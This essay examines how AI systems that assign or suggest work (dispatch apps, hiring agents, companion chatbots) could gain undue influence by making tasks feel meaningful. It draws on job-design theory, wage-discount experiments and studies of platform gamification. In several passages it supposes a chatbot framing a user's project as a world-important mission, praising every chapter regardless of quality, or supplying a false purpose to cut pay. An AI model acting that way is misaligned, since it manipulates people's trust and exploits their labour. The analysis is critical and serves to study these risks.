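# Meaningful work as a source of AI influence over people

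## What it means for an AI system to give people work

An AI system gives a person work when its output determines, or at least strongly suggests, what that person does next. Taxi apps and staff rostering software have done this for years, and AI systems now also hire people and propose projects to them in conversation. Many adults get much of their sense of purpose from work, and people will put up with a lot for a purpose, so a system that hands out purposeful work might gain influence over people that it should not have.

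The phrase "strongly suggests" belongs in the definition because an AI system can direct people without giving an order. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they deal with on the job. They call a system a "manager" when people organise their work around its output by default, whether that default comes from a formal rule or only from colleagues' expectations. The system can be simple, since their sample includes programs that follow fixed rules.

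People get work from such systems in four main ways:

- Platform dispatch: Uber's software picks a driver near the passenger and offers that driver the trip.
- Workplace scheduling: two of the people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were crew members at chain businesses who worked under an automated scheduling system.
- Hiring by AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email and payments: an agent took on human staff for a shop called Andon Market, and the website RentAHuman lets agents book people for errands.
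- Suggestions from assistants and companion chatbots: a user mentions being bored, and the chatbot proposes a novel, offers an outline and asks about chapter one the next day. (At the far end, a chatbot tells its user that the project is a mission of world importance.)

Dispatch already reaches a lot of people. Swaner (2026) found in *Surveilled and Directed* that more than one in five New Yorkers do gig jobs. The work need not be physical. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that online platforms pass small tasks to people all over the world, including labelling data for AI.

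Drivers, rostered staff and people hired by an agent are all paid, but users who act on a chatbot's suggestion are not. If they are still writing a novel that a chatbot suggested three months earlier, it is because they find the work interesting, believe it is important, or value the chatbot's companionship. So the psychology of meaning explains more of their motivation than it does for paid workers, even though psychologists developed most of it by studying ordinary paid jobs.

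### Meaningful work and the job characteristics model

Meaningful work is work that feels significant to the person doing it and worth doing for more than the pay. *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) distinguishes it from decent work, which provides the fair pay, security, reasonable hours and safety that every job should have. A job can meet these conditions and still feel pointless, and people can find meaning in work that pays badly. Many people have meaningful work. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026), more than 80% of workers find their work useful.

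The definition of meaningful work depends on how a person experiences the work, so it includes tasks that someone finds deeply meaningful because of a false belief about them.

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, tried to pin down which features of a job produce the experience. Their job characteristics model has five:

- Skill variety: how many different activities and talents the job calls for.
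- Task identity: how far the worker completes a whole, identifiable piece of work, from beginning to end.
- Task significance: how much the job affects the lives or work of other people.
- Autonomy: how much freedom the worker has over the schedule and the procedure.
- Feedback: how directly and clearly the work itself shows the worker how well it is going.

Skill variety, task identity and task significance help make work feel meaningful. Autonomy helps the worker feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know the results. When all three psychological states are present, the worker feels good after doing well and bad after doing badly, and so keeps trying without anyone pushing. Hackman and Oldham describe this as a self-perpetuating cycle that lasts until one of the states disappears or the person stops caring about the inner reward.

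To illustrate significance, they say that a worker who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes is much more likely to find the job meaningful than one who fills small boxes with paper clips, though the skill involved may be about the same. They also allow that a job that stretches several skills can mean an enormous amount to someone even if it matters little in any absolute sense, as puzzles can.

The model combines the five ratings into a single number, the motivating potential score:

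*Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback*

Each rating runs from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Because autonomy and feedback multiply everything else, a very low rating on either makes the score low, while a low rating on variety, identity or significance alone does not.

Two invented cases show how the score works. In the first, a courier works under an app that picks each order and dictates the route, so autonomy is 2. The work is repetitive (variety 2) and covers only one leg of a parcel's journey (identity 2). But the app shows the courier that the bag holds somebody's medicine, so significance is 5, and it confirms each delivery and whether it was on time, so feedback is 6. The score is 3 × 2 × 6 = 36. In the second, a person is writing a history of their own street for the neighbours. Variety is 5, identity 6, significance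 5 and autonomy 6, but the writer has little sign of how well the work is going, so feedback is 3. The score is 5.33 × 6 × 3 = 96.

A useful comparison is the same courier a year earlier, before the app, planning the rounds alone and not knowing what was in the bags.

| | Courier, own rounds | Courier, app-directed | Self-chosen project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Task identity | 2 | 2 | 6 |
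| Task significance | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Feedback | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Motivating potential | 30 | 36 | 96 |
| Plain sum of the five | 14 | 17 | 25 |

The score rose from 30 to 36 even though the app took away more than half of the courier's autonomy. Software can easily supply significance with a line of text about the customer and feedback with a progress bar, without giving the worker any more say.

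The street historian is vulnerable to something similar if a chatbot praises every chapter. Strictly, the praise should not change the feedback rating, because the model's questionnaire measures comments from supervisors and co-workers separately and the formula leaves them out. But a historian with no other readers may not separate the praise from the feedback that the formula counts. If the praise raised the historian's feedback rating from 3 to 6, the score would double to 192, whether or not the chapters were good.

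### How well the model has held up

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The sense of meaningfulness correlated at 0.64 with both internal motivation and general job satisfaction, which is high for this kind of research, but at only 0.13 with supervisors' ratings of the employee's work. Task significance correlated at 0.32 with internal motivation, but this fell to 0.07 when they controlled for the sense of meaningfulness. In their data, task significance therefore motivated people almost entirely by making the work feel meaningful.

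Later research has largely supported the list of five characteristics, but not most of the rest of the model. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) found strong support for the link between the characteristics and how people feel about their jobs. It found little support for the idea that the characteristics work through the three psychological states, so the drop from 0.32 to 0.07 should be given little weight.

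The evidence is weakest for the formula's multiplication. Fried and Ferris (1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* and, according to Boonzaier and colleagues, concluded that adding up the five ratings predicts work outcomes better than the formula does. A test on 1,193 blue-collar men in Ontario also favoured the plain sum, and another on 195 positions found no evidence for multiplying. The exception is a small study of 94 nursing employees, in which the multiplied score did better on a narrower question, detecting differences between kinds of people.

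The choice of formula changes what one should expect from a system that removes autonomy. Under the multiplied formula, such a system partly defeats itself, because cutting the app-directed courier's autonomy from 2 to 1 halves the score, from 36 to 18. Under the plain sum, the same cut lowers the score only from 17 to 16, and one more point of significance makes up the loss. If the sum is closer to the truth, as the evidence indicates, we can't count on people losing interest in work merely because they no longer have any say in it.

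Most of these studies correlate answers that the same people gave on the same questionnaire, and some researchers think the influence runs both ways, because contented workers rate their jobs more generously. The model also predicts satisfaction much better than job performance. Boonzaier and colleagues report pooled correlations with performance of between 0 and 0.13.

The gap between felt and real significance is modest in ordinary jobs. When Hackman and Oldham compared employees' ratings of their jobs with those of researchers who had watched the same jobs, the median correlation was 0.65. Employees see colleagues, customers and finished products, which keeps their beliefs about their work roughly accurate. A person working alone on a project that a chatbot proposed may have none of these checks.

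### Adopting a goal and being pressed into it

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s on, starts from people's needs instead of the features of a job. According to the theory, people do well when three needs are met: autonomy, competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (having ties to others who care). Ghosh and colleagues draw on closely related ideas when they list social connection, autonomy and a feeling of competence among the things people need from work.

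Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean the sense that an action is one's own, whereas in Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model it means discretion over schedule and method. A surgeon who follows a strict checklist has little discretion over it but may endorse every line. A freelancer can set their own hours and still feel driven by fear of the next bad rating.

The theory ranks motives by how far the person has made them their own. At the first level, people act for a reward or to avoid a penalty. At the second, which Deci and Ryan call introjection, people put pressure on themselves and act to escape guilt or protect their pride. At the third, they identify with the goal, meaning they have considered it and think it worthwhile. At the fourth, the goal also fits with the rest of what they value. At the fifth, they do the thing because they enjoy it.

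A person adopts a goal when their motivation reaches at least identification, and is pressed into it when they act only because of reward, penalty or guilt. Introjection, where the motive is guilt, is hard to recognize because it looks like dedication from outside. Two people might each spend every evening on a project that an assistant suggested, one because they have thought about it and want it finished, the other because they would otherwise feel they had let the assistant down. The difference between them becomes visible when somebody gives them a good reason to stop.

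Even a very high score on the standard measure of motivation in job characteristics research does not show whether the person chose the goal. One of Hackman and Oldham's questions is whether employees feel personal satisfaction when they do the job well, and another is whether they feel bad and unhappy when they find they have done it poorly. Answering "yes" to either raises the score for internal motivation, though the second feeling could just as well come from guilt.

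Influence is undue when it exploits people's trust, dependence or false beliefs, so that what they do no longer reflects their own judgement. Even strong influence that leads people to do a lot of work is not undue if it works by giving them true reasons, which they remain free to weigh and reject.

By this standard, the app that mentions the medicine does nothing wrong if the bag holds medicine and the courier can turn the job down. If the bag holds something else, the same message would mislead the courier. Real cases are seldom this clear, and judging them takes more detailed tests of honesty, dependence and freedom to leave.

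### How common it is

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor, evaluate or reward work, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines it similarly and reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries.

According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, a summary of that survey, 90% of American managers say their firm has at least one such tool. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain is 79%, and the figure for Japan is 40%. For tools that instruct workers, by setting schedules, allocating tasks or clients, or giving directions, the figures are 90% for the United States, 69% for the four European countries and 25% for Japan.

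Surveys of workers are a better guide than these numbers to how many people take their work from software, and they give much lower figures. The OECD counted a firm if it had any of 15 different uses anywhere in the firm, including software that merely records working time, and it acknowledges that this broad definition raises the totals. A firm can also own a scheduling tool that affects only a tenth of its staff. The newest worker figures come from Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), published that October using data from 2024. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) covers the same countries, and *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) covers the United States.

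| Survey | Who answered | Software assigns their tasks | Software sets their hours or shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound | EU employees, 2024 | 18% | 10% |
| Joint Research Centre | EU workers, 2024–2025 | 21% | 24% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | 1,273 US workers, July 2024 | 32% | 34% |

The two European surveys give similar figures for tasks but very different ones for hours. Eurofound counted employees whose hours a program "determines", while the Joint Research Centre counted automatic allocation of rosters or shifts. This difference in wording may explain the gap, but this is a guess. The American figures include people who answered "some of the time"; about 15% said that software assigns their tasks all the time. These American figures are also based on workers' impressions, and Hertel-Fernandez warns that people may miss software that runs out of sight or imagine software that isn't there.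 Together, the surveys suggest that software assigns tasks to roughly one in five workers in the EU and up to one in three in the United States. None of them counts people hired by an AI agent or people who took up a project because a chatbot suggested it.

This kind of work extends beyond couriers and warehouse staff. Eurofound found algorithmic management most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport, and among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators. In the United States, its use hardly varies with education but does vary with race. 52% of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers told Hertel-Fernandez that software sets their schedules at least some of the time, compared with 30% of White workers. He attributes this to the occupations and industries in which they work.

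## What people give up for work that feels meaningful

People will work longer and for less money when a task feels meaningful. Researchers measure how much less through the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which someone will take or continue a job. If a person would do a job for 20 an hour when it feels neutral and for 17 when it feels meaningful, the feeling is worth 3 an hour to them. Anyone who can produce that feeling, truthfully or not, could get them to do the job for up to 3 an hour less.

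In every experiment on what people give up for meaningful work, the employer was a researcher, a company or an aid organisation, never an AI system. The experiments are still relevant because in some of them a few lines of text were enough to change people's behaviour.

### Letter sheets and Lego figures

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) deliberately used a minimal definition of meaning. They counted work as meaningful if another person acknowledged it, or if the worker could connect it to some purpose, even one the worker didn't care about. They then removed as much of this meaning as they could from dull tasks.

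In one experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter "s". The first sheet paid 55 cents and each further sheet paid 5 cents less, and students could stop whenever they chose. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. A second group left their sheets unsigned, and the experimenter put each one on a pile without looking at it. For the third group, the experimenter shredded each sheet immediately.

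Students whose sheets were filed completed 9.03 on average, compared with 6.77 when the sheets were put on a pile and 6.34 when they were shredded. Almost half of the filing group kept working until the pay reached zero. The lowest pay students would accept averaged about 15 cents a sheet with filing, 26 cents with the pile and 28 cents with the shredder. The difference between the pile and the shredder was not statistically significant, so ignoring students' work discouraged them about as much as destroying it in front of them.

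A student who cared only about money should have kept working longest when the sheets were shredded, because nobody could have caught them cheating. Acknowledging the work also cost the employer very little. Students whose work was acknowledged completed an average of 2.26 more sheets than those whose work went on the pile, for 41 cents more in pay, or about 18 cents per extra sheet.

In the other experiment, forty male Harvard undergraduates built identical 40-piece Lego figures, earning $2.00 for the first and 11 cents less for each one after that. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. The median student stopped when the pay fell to $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in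 the second.

Seeing their work taken apart also changed how the students weighed effort against pay. Among those whose figures were left whole, fast builders made many more than slow ones (a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output). The correlation was 0.25, and not statistically significant, for students whose figures were taken apart. Ariely and colleagues had expected that students in a pointless job might weigh pay against effort more strictly, but these students seem to have lost interest in the trade-off.

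When the researchers paid other people to predict the result, most got the direction right, but their average guess was only half the size of the effect. If people underestimate how much a little meaning affects others, they may well underestimate how much it affects themselves. However, both samples were small, and the students had little at stake and could leave at any time.

### A story about tumour cells

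Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, studied the question in a real labour market. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They all did the same job, clicking on the centre of each cell in a series of images. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent an image until it reached 2 cents.

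One group saw a video that thanked them, explained that researchers had more medical images than they could label, and described the cells as cancerous tumour cells. A second group received only the instruction to mark "objects of interest". A third group received the same instruction and also learned that nobody would keep their labels.

| | Tumour story | No explanation | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
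| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The best-supported result is that the story raised the share of workers who labelled five or more images by 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a quarter. It did not make them significantly more accurate. Discarding the labels lowered accuracy but did not significantly lower output. The differences in hourly pay were not statistically significant, though they fit the idea that workers accept lower pay for meaningful work.

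The images in this experiment came from a pool of ten photoshopped look-alikes, so the labels are very unlikely to have helped anyone study cancer. Yet one American worker wrote afterwards, "I felt it was a privilege to work on something so important." The stakes were a few cents and a few minutes, and nobody came to harm. But the experiment matters a good deal for the question of undue influence, because the extra work came from a belief that was probably false and that the workers had no way to check.

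### Salaries and bids

*Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work* (Hu and Hirsh, 2017) reports larger sums, though mostly from answers to hypothetical questions. Hu and Hirsh asked 245 Americans to name one job they could do that would feel meaningful and one that would not, and to give the lowest salary they would realistically accept for each. The averages were $32,666 for the meaningful job and $52,498 for the meaningless one. The average of the individual discounts was 32%.

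Hu and Hirsh treat this 32% as an upper limit, because it compares the most and least meaningful jobs that people could think of. The jobs also differed in more than meaning. A teacher and an accountant, for example, have different hours, colleagues and prospects. People may also have had typical salaries in mind, although the jobs most often called meaningful paid more on average than those most often called meaningless. People often disagreed about which jobs were meaningful, and 44% of the jobs listed as meaningful were listed as meaningless by someone else.

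To hold the job constant, Hu and Hirsh gave another 303 people a description of a job as a lawyer, primary school teacher or delivery driver. Half of them first wrote about how the job might give them a sense of purpose. For the lawyer's job, those who did this would accept a salary of $51,444, 21% less than the $65,039 that the others would accept. The exercise made no difference for the teaching and delivery jobs.

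The result for drivers suggests that describing a job's purpose won't always lower the pay people will accept. Hu and Hirsh suggest that people may give up money for meaning only once their pay passes some minimum. But in their first study, people from poorer households were willing to give up about the same percentage of pay as everyone else, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The participants were also imagining the job, so the result is weak evidence about people who already deliver parcels for a living.

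*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) measured how much pay people asked for when real money was involved. Burbano set up a fictitious company on Mechanical Turk, and some of the 434 workers in her sample read about its charitable giving while they waited to hear whether they qualified. Each worker then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute task. The company drew a payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had accepted that amount, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

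Workers who read about the charity would accept 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents accepted by those who didn't, but the evidence for this difference is statistically weak. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading about the charity reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

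Burbano's other experiment took place on Elance, a marketplace where freelancers bid for jobs. A real start-up advertised data entry work and told some applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment and hoped they would support it. The message described no actual programme and made no specific commitment. Applicants who read it bid $73.10 on average, compared with $130.59 for those who did not. This 44% gap comes from only 79 people, and a few very high bids inflate it. Without the most extreme bids, and after adjusting for the applicants' characteristics, the message still lowered bids considerably, by about $28 to $33.

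It is not clear that these workers gave up pay for meaning. On Mechanical Turk, 46% of those who read about the charity agreed that it was a sign the employer was trustworthy. Workers who took the charity as a sign that they would be treated well asked for less pay, and this link was stronger than the one between feeling good about the work and asking for less. They may therefore have given up some of the pay because they expected fair treatment, in which case they would be worse off if the employer treated them badly.

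### When a good cause leads people to cheat

Purpose does not reliably make people more conscientious. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired workers online and told some of them about the employer's good works. This led 20% more of them to shirk their main duty in the working paper, which covers more than 3,000 workers, and 24% more in the published version, which covers more than 1,500.

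List and Momeni explain this by moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have done good to let themselves behave worse. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a similar result in which people hired for tedious tasks were more likely to cheat when they knew their employer was donating to UNICEF.

*Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019), however, found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others. The two findings are compatible, because offering to do more and cutting corners when nobody is looking are different behaviours. One possible explanation for the cheating is that the employer donates however carelessly the worker clicks, so the worker can enjoy the credit and slack off. The tumour story gave workers a reason to be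 careful, and their accuracy did not fall. But nobody has compared the two kinds of purpose directly, so this is a guess.

### Whether an AI system could get the same discount

The experiments on Mechanical Turk are the closest to work assigned by software. Workers had almost no contact with anyone, and all the meaning came from a video or a short text. An AI system can write such a text, and a different one for each worker, so there is no obvious reason the effect should need a human manager.

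These findings may not apply to AI systems. For Ariely and colleagues, acknowledgement means that another person notices the work, and nobody knows whether people value being noticed by software as much. The workers who accepted lower pay from a charitable employer seem to have inferred something about how that employer would treat them, and they might not infer the same about an AI system. In all of these experiments, the workers also believed that people would benefit from their work or that people ran the company.

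The experiments may also understate what a chatbot could do. They delivered a fixed message once, for tasks that took minutes or at most a few weeks. A chatbot can find out what a user cares about, explain how the project relates to it, and repeat that message every day for months. A direct test would give people the same task and explanation, and vary only whether they believed a person or an AI system had assigned it. A second version could vary who benefits. Without such a test, figures like 11% or 44% are not reliable estimates of the discount an AI system would get.

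### What unemployment takes away besides income

People who are out of work lack more than a reason to do a particular task. The best-known account of what they lack comes from the Austrian-born social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s, she, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian community whose factory had closed in the Depression. They found that people did less even though they had almost unlimited free time, and even borrowed fewer books from the library. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from the study who longed to return to the factory and said it was "not only for the money".

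Jahoda later argued that besides its obvious function of providing income, a job has five others that people hardly notice until they lose them. It divides up the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, ties them to goals larger than their own, gives them a status and an identity, and forces them to be active. On her account, unemployment does psychological damage because few other institutions provide all five.

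The theory suggests that the people most open to being given a purpose might be those who are out of work, have recently retired or fallen ill, or are legally barred from working. It also suggests why a chatbot's project might appeal to them. For the user whose chatbot proposed a novel and asked about chapter one the next day, the daily question gives the day some structure and keeps them active, the conversation feels like company, and the novel gives them an answer when somebody asks what they do. The project could fill much of the gap left by a lost job, even if the novel is mediocre.

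This prediction from the theory is difficult to test. Unemployed people have less money than employed people and differ from them in many other ways, so simply comparing the two groups can't isolate what work itself provides.

### A job compared with the same amount of cash

Hussam and colleagues got round this problem with an experiment in the camps in Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. The refugees have no legal right to work there, and 78% of the sample met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. The researchers recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and divided them at random, by neighbourhood, into three groups for eight weeks:

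- A control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short weekly survey.
- A cash group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering the same survey.
- A work group did a part-time job for 150 taka a day, three days a week on average, which also came to 450 taka.

The job took about two and a half hours a day. Four times a day, workers walked around their part of the camp and ticked off on a picture sheet what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The researchers explained that aid organisations would use the data to provide better services.

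Work improved a combined index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units relative to the control group. Cash alone improved it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which makes it less likely that they reported better wellbeing just to please the researchers.

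After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Those people then chose between working unpaid and receiving up to 200 taka for answering a brief survey. Of all the former workers, 55% preferred the unpaid work even to 200 taka, which was more than a day's wage and about equal to the average refugee's savings. (The paper's abstract gives 66% for the share willing to forgo cash.) The choices were real, and 99% of those who wanted the extra week completed the work.

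To check whether the workers hoped a good impression would lead to another job, the researchers gave half of the participants a certificate they could show to employers. The certificate made no difference to their wellbeing. Six weeks later, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one.

Work had a value beyond the money, but the results only partly support Jahoda's list. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men in particular ranked themselves higher in the family when they had the job, and lower when they received only cash. A calendar showing the working days did not help, which is slight evidence against the importance of structure. People who had previously been idle for more of the day did not benefit more than others. There was little evidence that the job's community purpose mattered.

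That last result suggests that people may accept a project mainly because it lets them feel useful to those close to them, and that the grand mission attached to it may matter less than it seems to. Hussam and colleagues caution that they mostly did not vary these features at random, so they can't rule any of them out.

The benefit also depended on doing the work. Wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person had last worked. This could give people a reason to want another task soon after finishing one. But the end of the job did no measurable harm, and six weeks later former workers still reported less stress than the control group.

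We can't assume the 70% applies to people in rich countries with free time and an internet connection, because the refugees had fled a massacre and had almost nothing to do. In Hu and Hirsh's first study, people without a job offered about the same percentage discount for meaningful work as those with one, which is some evidence against the idea that people without work will give up more pay for meaning.

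### Who gains from the lower wage

A lower reservation wage does not by itself mean that anyone is worse off. Suppose again that someone needs at least 20 an hour to take neutral work and 17 to take meaningful work. The meaning creates a gain of 3 an hour, and the wage determines how the worker and employer split it.

| Hourly wage | Purpose is real? | Employer saves | Worker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
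| 20 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| 18.50 | Yes | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 17 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 17 | No | 3 | −3 |

At 20, the worker gets the meaning on top of the full wage. At 17, the worker is exactly as well off as in a neutral job at 20, and the employer keeps the whole gain. In the last row, the purpose is false. The worker accepts 17 for a job they would have refused for less than 20, and so unknowingly loses 3 an hour, or 3,000 over 1,000 hours.

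Competition pushes the wage up, because an employer who pays 17 will lose staff to a rival who offers equally meaningful work at 18. The wage also depends on how the two sides set it. On Elance, the freelancers named their own price, so those who liked the start-up's message gave the discount without being asked.

An employer who sets one wage usually has to leave some of the gain from meaningful work with the workers. For example, three people might each need 20 to do neutral work but accept 14, 17 and 19 for the meaningful version. To hire all three at one wage, the employer must pay 19. The meaning is worth 10 in total (6 + 3 + 1), of which the employer saves 3 and the workers keep 7. If the employer could pay each person their minimum, it would save all 10.

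Employers seldom know the lowest pay a person would accept for work that feels meaningful, since people have good reason to hide it. An AI system that has talked with someone for weeks about what matters to them might be able to guess it. An assistant that both discusses a person's hopes with them and negotiates their pay on someone else's behalf would therefore have a serious conflict of interest.

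People who find work meaningful may also do more of it at a lower rate of pay. The Lego students whose figures stayed whole earned more in total than the others ($14.40 against $11.52), but less per figure ($1.36 against $1.60). Whether this was worthwhile for them depends on what else they could have done with the time. Someone working on a project that a chatbot suggested is unpaid from the start, so they give up time rather than wages, and perhaps money they spend on the project.

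### Fair exchange or exploitation

The lower wage can be defended as fair because people also accept less money for a short commute or a pleasant office, and no one thinks this is sinister. A worker who accepts 17 for a job they find worthwhile, knowing what it involves and what else is on offer, has given up money for something they wanted. The refugees' job did more for them than the same money without the job, so it would be odd to say that offering it wronged them.

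Yet a deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called mutually advantageous exploitation. Suppose an aid organisation had read the results from the camps and stopped paying its workers. Many would probably have stayed, and might still have felt better than when they were idle. But they would have agreed largely because the law had closed off their other options, and the organisation would have taken advantage of that.

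People with a strong sense of calling are in a similar position, except that their own conscience holds them. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers, many of whom described their work as a personal calling. The modern idea of a calling is mostly about self-fulfilment, but the zookeepers' idea was closer to that of the Protestant reformers, for whom a calling was a place in the world that a person had a duty to fill.

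According to *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, a BYU News article from Thompson's university, zookeepers who saw their work as a calling were more satisfied and found meaning and identity in it. They also put up with low pay, lost personal time, and uncomfortable and sometimes dangerous work. A sense of duty weakens a worker's bargaining position, because a worker's main threat is to leave, and a keeper who feels morally bound to the animals can't make that threat convincingly. The employer can profit from this without having intended it.

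Asking whether the worker agreed is therefore too crude a test. The keeper may have freely accepted a low salary but never agreed to give up weekends, and then find each request for one more weekend impossible to refuse. It is more useful to ask whether the worker would accept each sacrifice on its own merits, and whether refusing it would mean losing the work they love.

Other people are poor judges of what workers give up for meaningful work. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) found that people consider bad treatment more legitimate when they think the worker is passionate about the job. The evidence comes from seven studies and a meta-analysis, with more than 2,400 participants in all according to Duke University's *Love your job?* (2019). In one study, participants read about an artist whose boss made demands far outside the job description,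 such as leaving a family day at the park or cleaning the office bathroom. They considered the demands more legitimate if they were told the artist was strongly passionate about the work. Participants also thought it more legitimate to exploit artists and social workers than shop assistants and bill collectors.

Participants assumed that passionate workers would have volunteered for the extra work anyway and that work is its own reward for them, and these two assumptions accounted for much of the effect. Either may be true of a particular worker and task. Someone who loves painting may happily stay late to finish a picture, but that doesn't mean they want to clean the bathroom. The effect was strongest among people who believe that the world is basically just, which fits Kim and colleagues' view that the two assumptions help observers feel comfortable about an injustice.

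The studies measured what observers thought of imaginary workers, so they do not show how often real managers behave this way. Participants also made the reverse inference, from mistreatment to passion. They rated a doctoral student as more passionate when the student's supervisor was described as abusive and setting unreasonable deadlines than when the supervisor behaved decently. Friends who see someone give up every evening to a chatbot's project could make the same mistake, taking the sacrifice as proof of how much the person loves the work and deciding not to step in.

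## How games and targets change how long people work

People will put a lot of effort into work that means little to them if it contains a game they want to win. A target can keep ride-hailing drivers on the road longer because they decide when to stop. Warehouse and factory staff mostly work fixed shifts, so a target can only make them work faster.

### Making out

The classic account is *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), in which the sociologist Michael Burawoy described an American engine plant where he had worked as a machine operator. The plant paid piece rates, meaning pay for each unit produced, and operators earned extra for anything above 100% of their quota. They called reaching their own target "making out". *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), which applies his ideas to management by software, recounts that the target varied with the machine, the job and the operator's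 experience. Some operators were content with 125%, while others were miserable below 140%. Everyone treated 140% as the ceiling because they expected management to tighten the rates if anyone went higher.

The game dominated life on the shop floor. A colleague who came over to chat would first ask whether you were making out. Workers who regularly won gained status, and "rate busters" who ignored the ceiling were shunned. Burawoy gave a ham to an experienced worker who had taught him how to improve his numbers. Luck also mattered, because some jobs were easy ("gravy") and on others ("stinkers") nobody could earn a bonus.

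Burawoy asked why workers work as hard as they do, whereas most managers ask why they don't work harder. He concluded that workers treat meeting the quota as a game. An operator trying to reach 140% of the quota by the end of the shift worries about the machine and about the colleague who is slow to bring parts. He rarely questions whether the quota is fair, because nobody can play seriously for a target while disputing the rules. Workers also direct their frustration at each other instead of at management. They end up consenting to the work, though no one has persuaded them that it matters or asked them to agree.

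On this account, people keep playing only if the outcome is uncertain but within reach, though it may not have to be within reach. Casas Gonzalez (2025) studied a medium-sized German electronics manufacturer whose workers tried very hard to meet targets that were unachievable in practice, and even organised themselves informally to do it. If people will chase a target they can't reach, whoever sets it has less reason to keep it realistic.

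### The devices platforms use

In the plant Burawoy studied, workers made their own game out of the company's quota. Platforms now supply much of the game too. *Visible hands* (Maffie, 2023) names Instacart, Uber and GrubHub among the large gig companies that use gamified rewards to keep people on the platform. Some common devices change what workers earn, while others change only what they notice.

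| Device | What the worker sees | What it encourages | Does it change pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold bonus | "Complete 20 trips for an extra 60" | Continuing until the threshold | Yes |
| Earnings-goal alert | A message that a round sum, or yesterday's total, is close | Doing one more job before logging off | No |
| Queued next job | A new job before the current one ends | Carrying on without a pause in which to decide | No |
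| Badge | A symbol for good service or a milestone | Repeating whatever earned it | Usually not |
| Streak | A count of jobs or days in a row | Accepting every job and not taking a day off | Sometimes |
| Ranking | "You are in the top 10% this week" | Keeping up with other people | Usually not |

With a threshold bonus, the average pay for each remaining trip rises as a driver gets closer to the threshold. In an invented example, each trip pays 10 and the twentieth adds a bonus of 60. A driver with *n* trips to go will earn 10*n* + 60 by finishing, an average of 10 + 60/*n* per trip.

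| Trips to go | Pay still to come | Average per remaining trip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 13 |
| 18 | 240 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 180 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |

The pull to continue therefore grows as the target nears, and it is strongest when the driver is most tired. Responding to it isn't irrational, because a driver with three trips to go will earn 90 by completing them.

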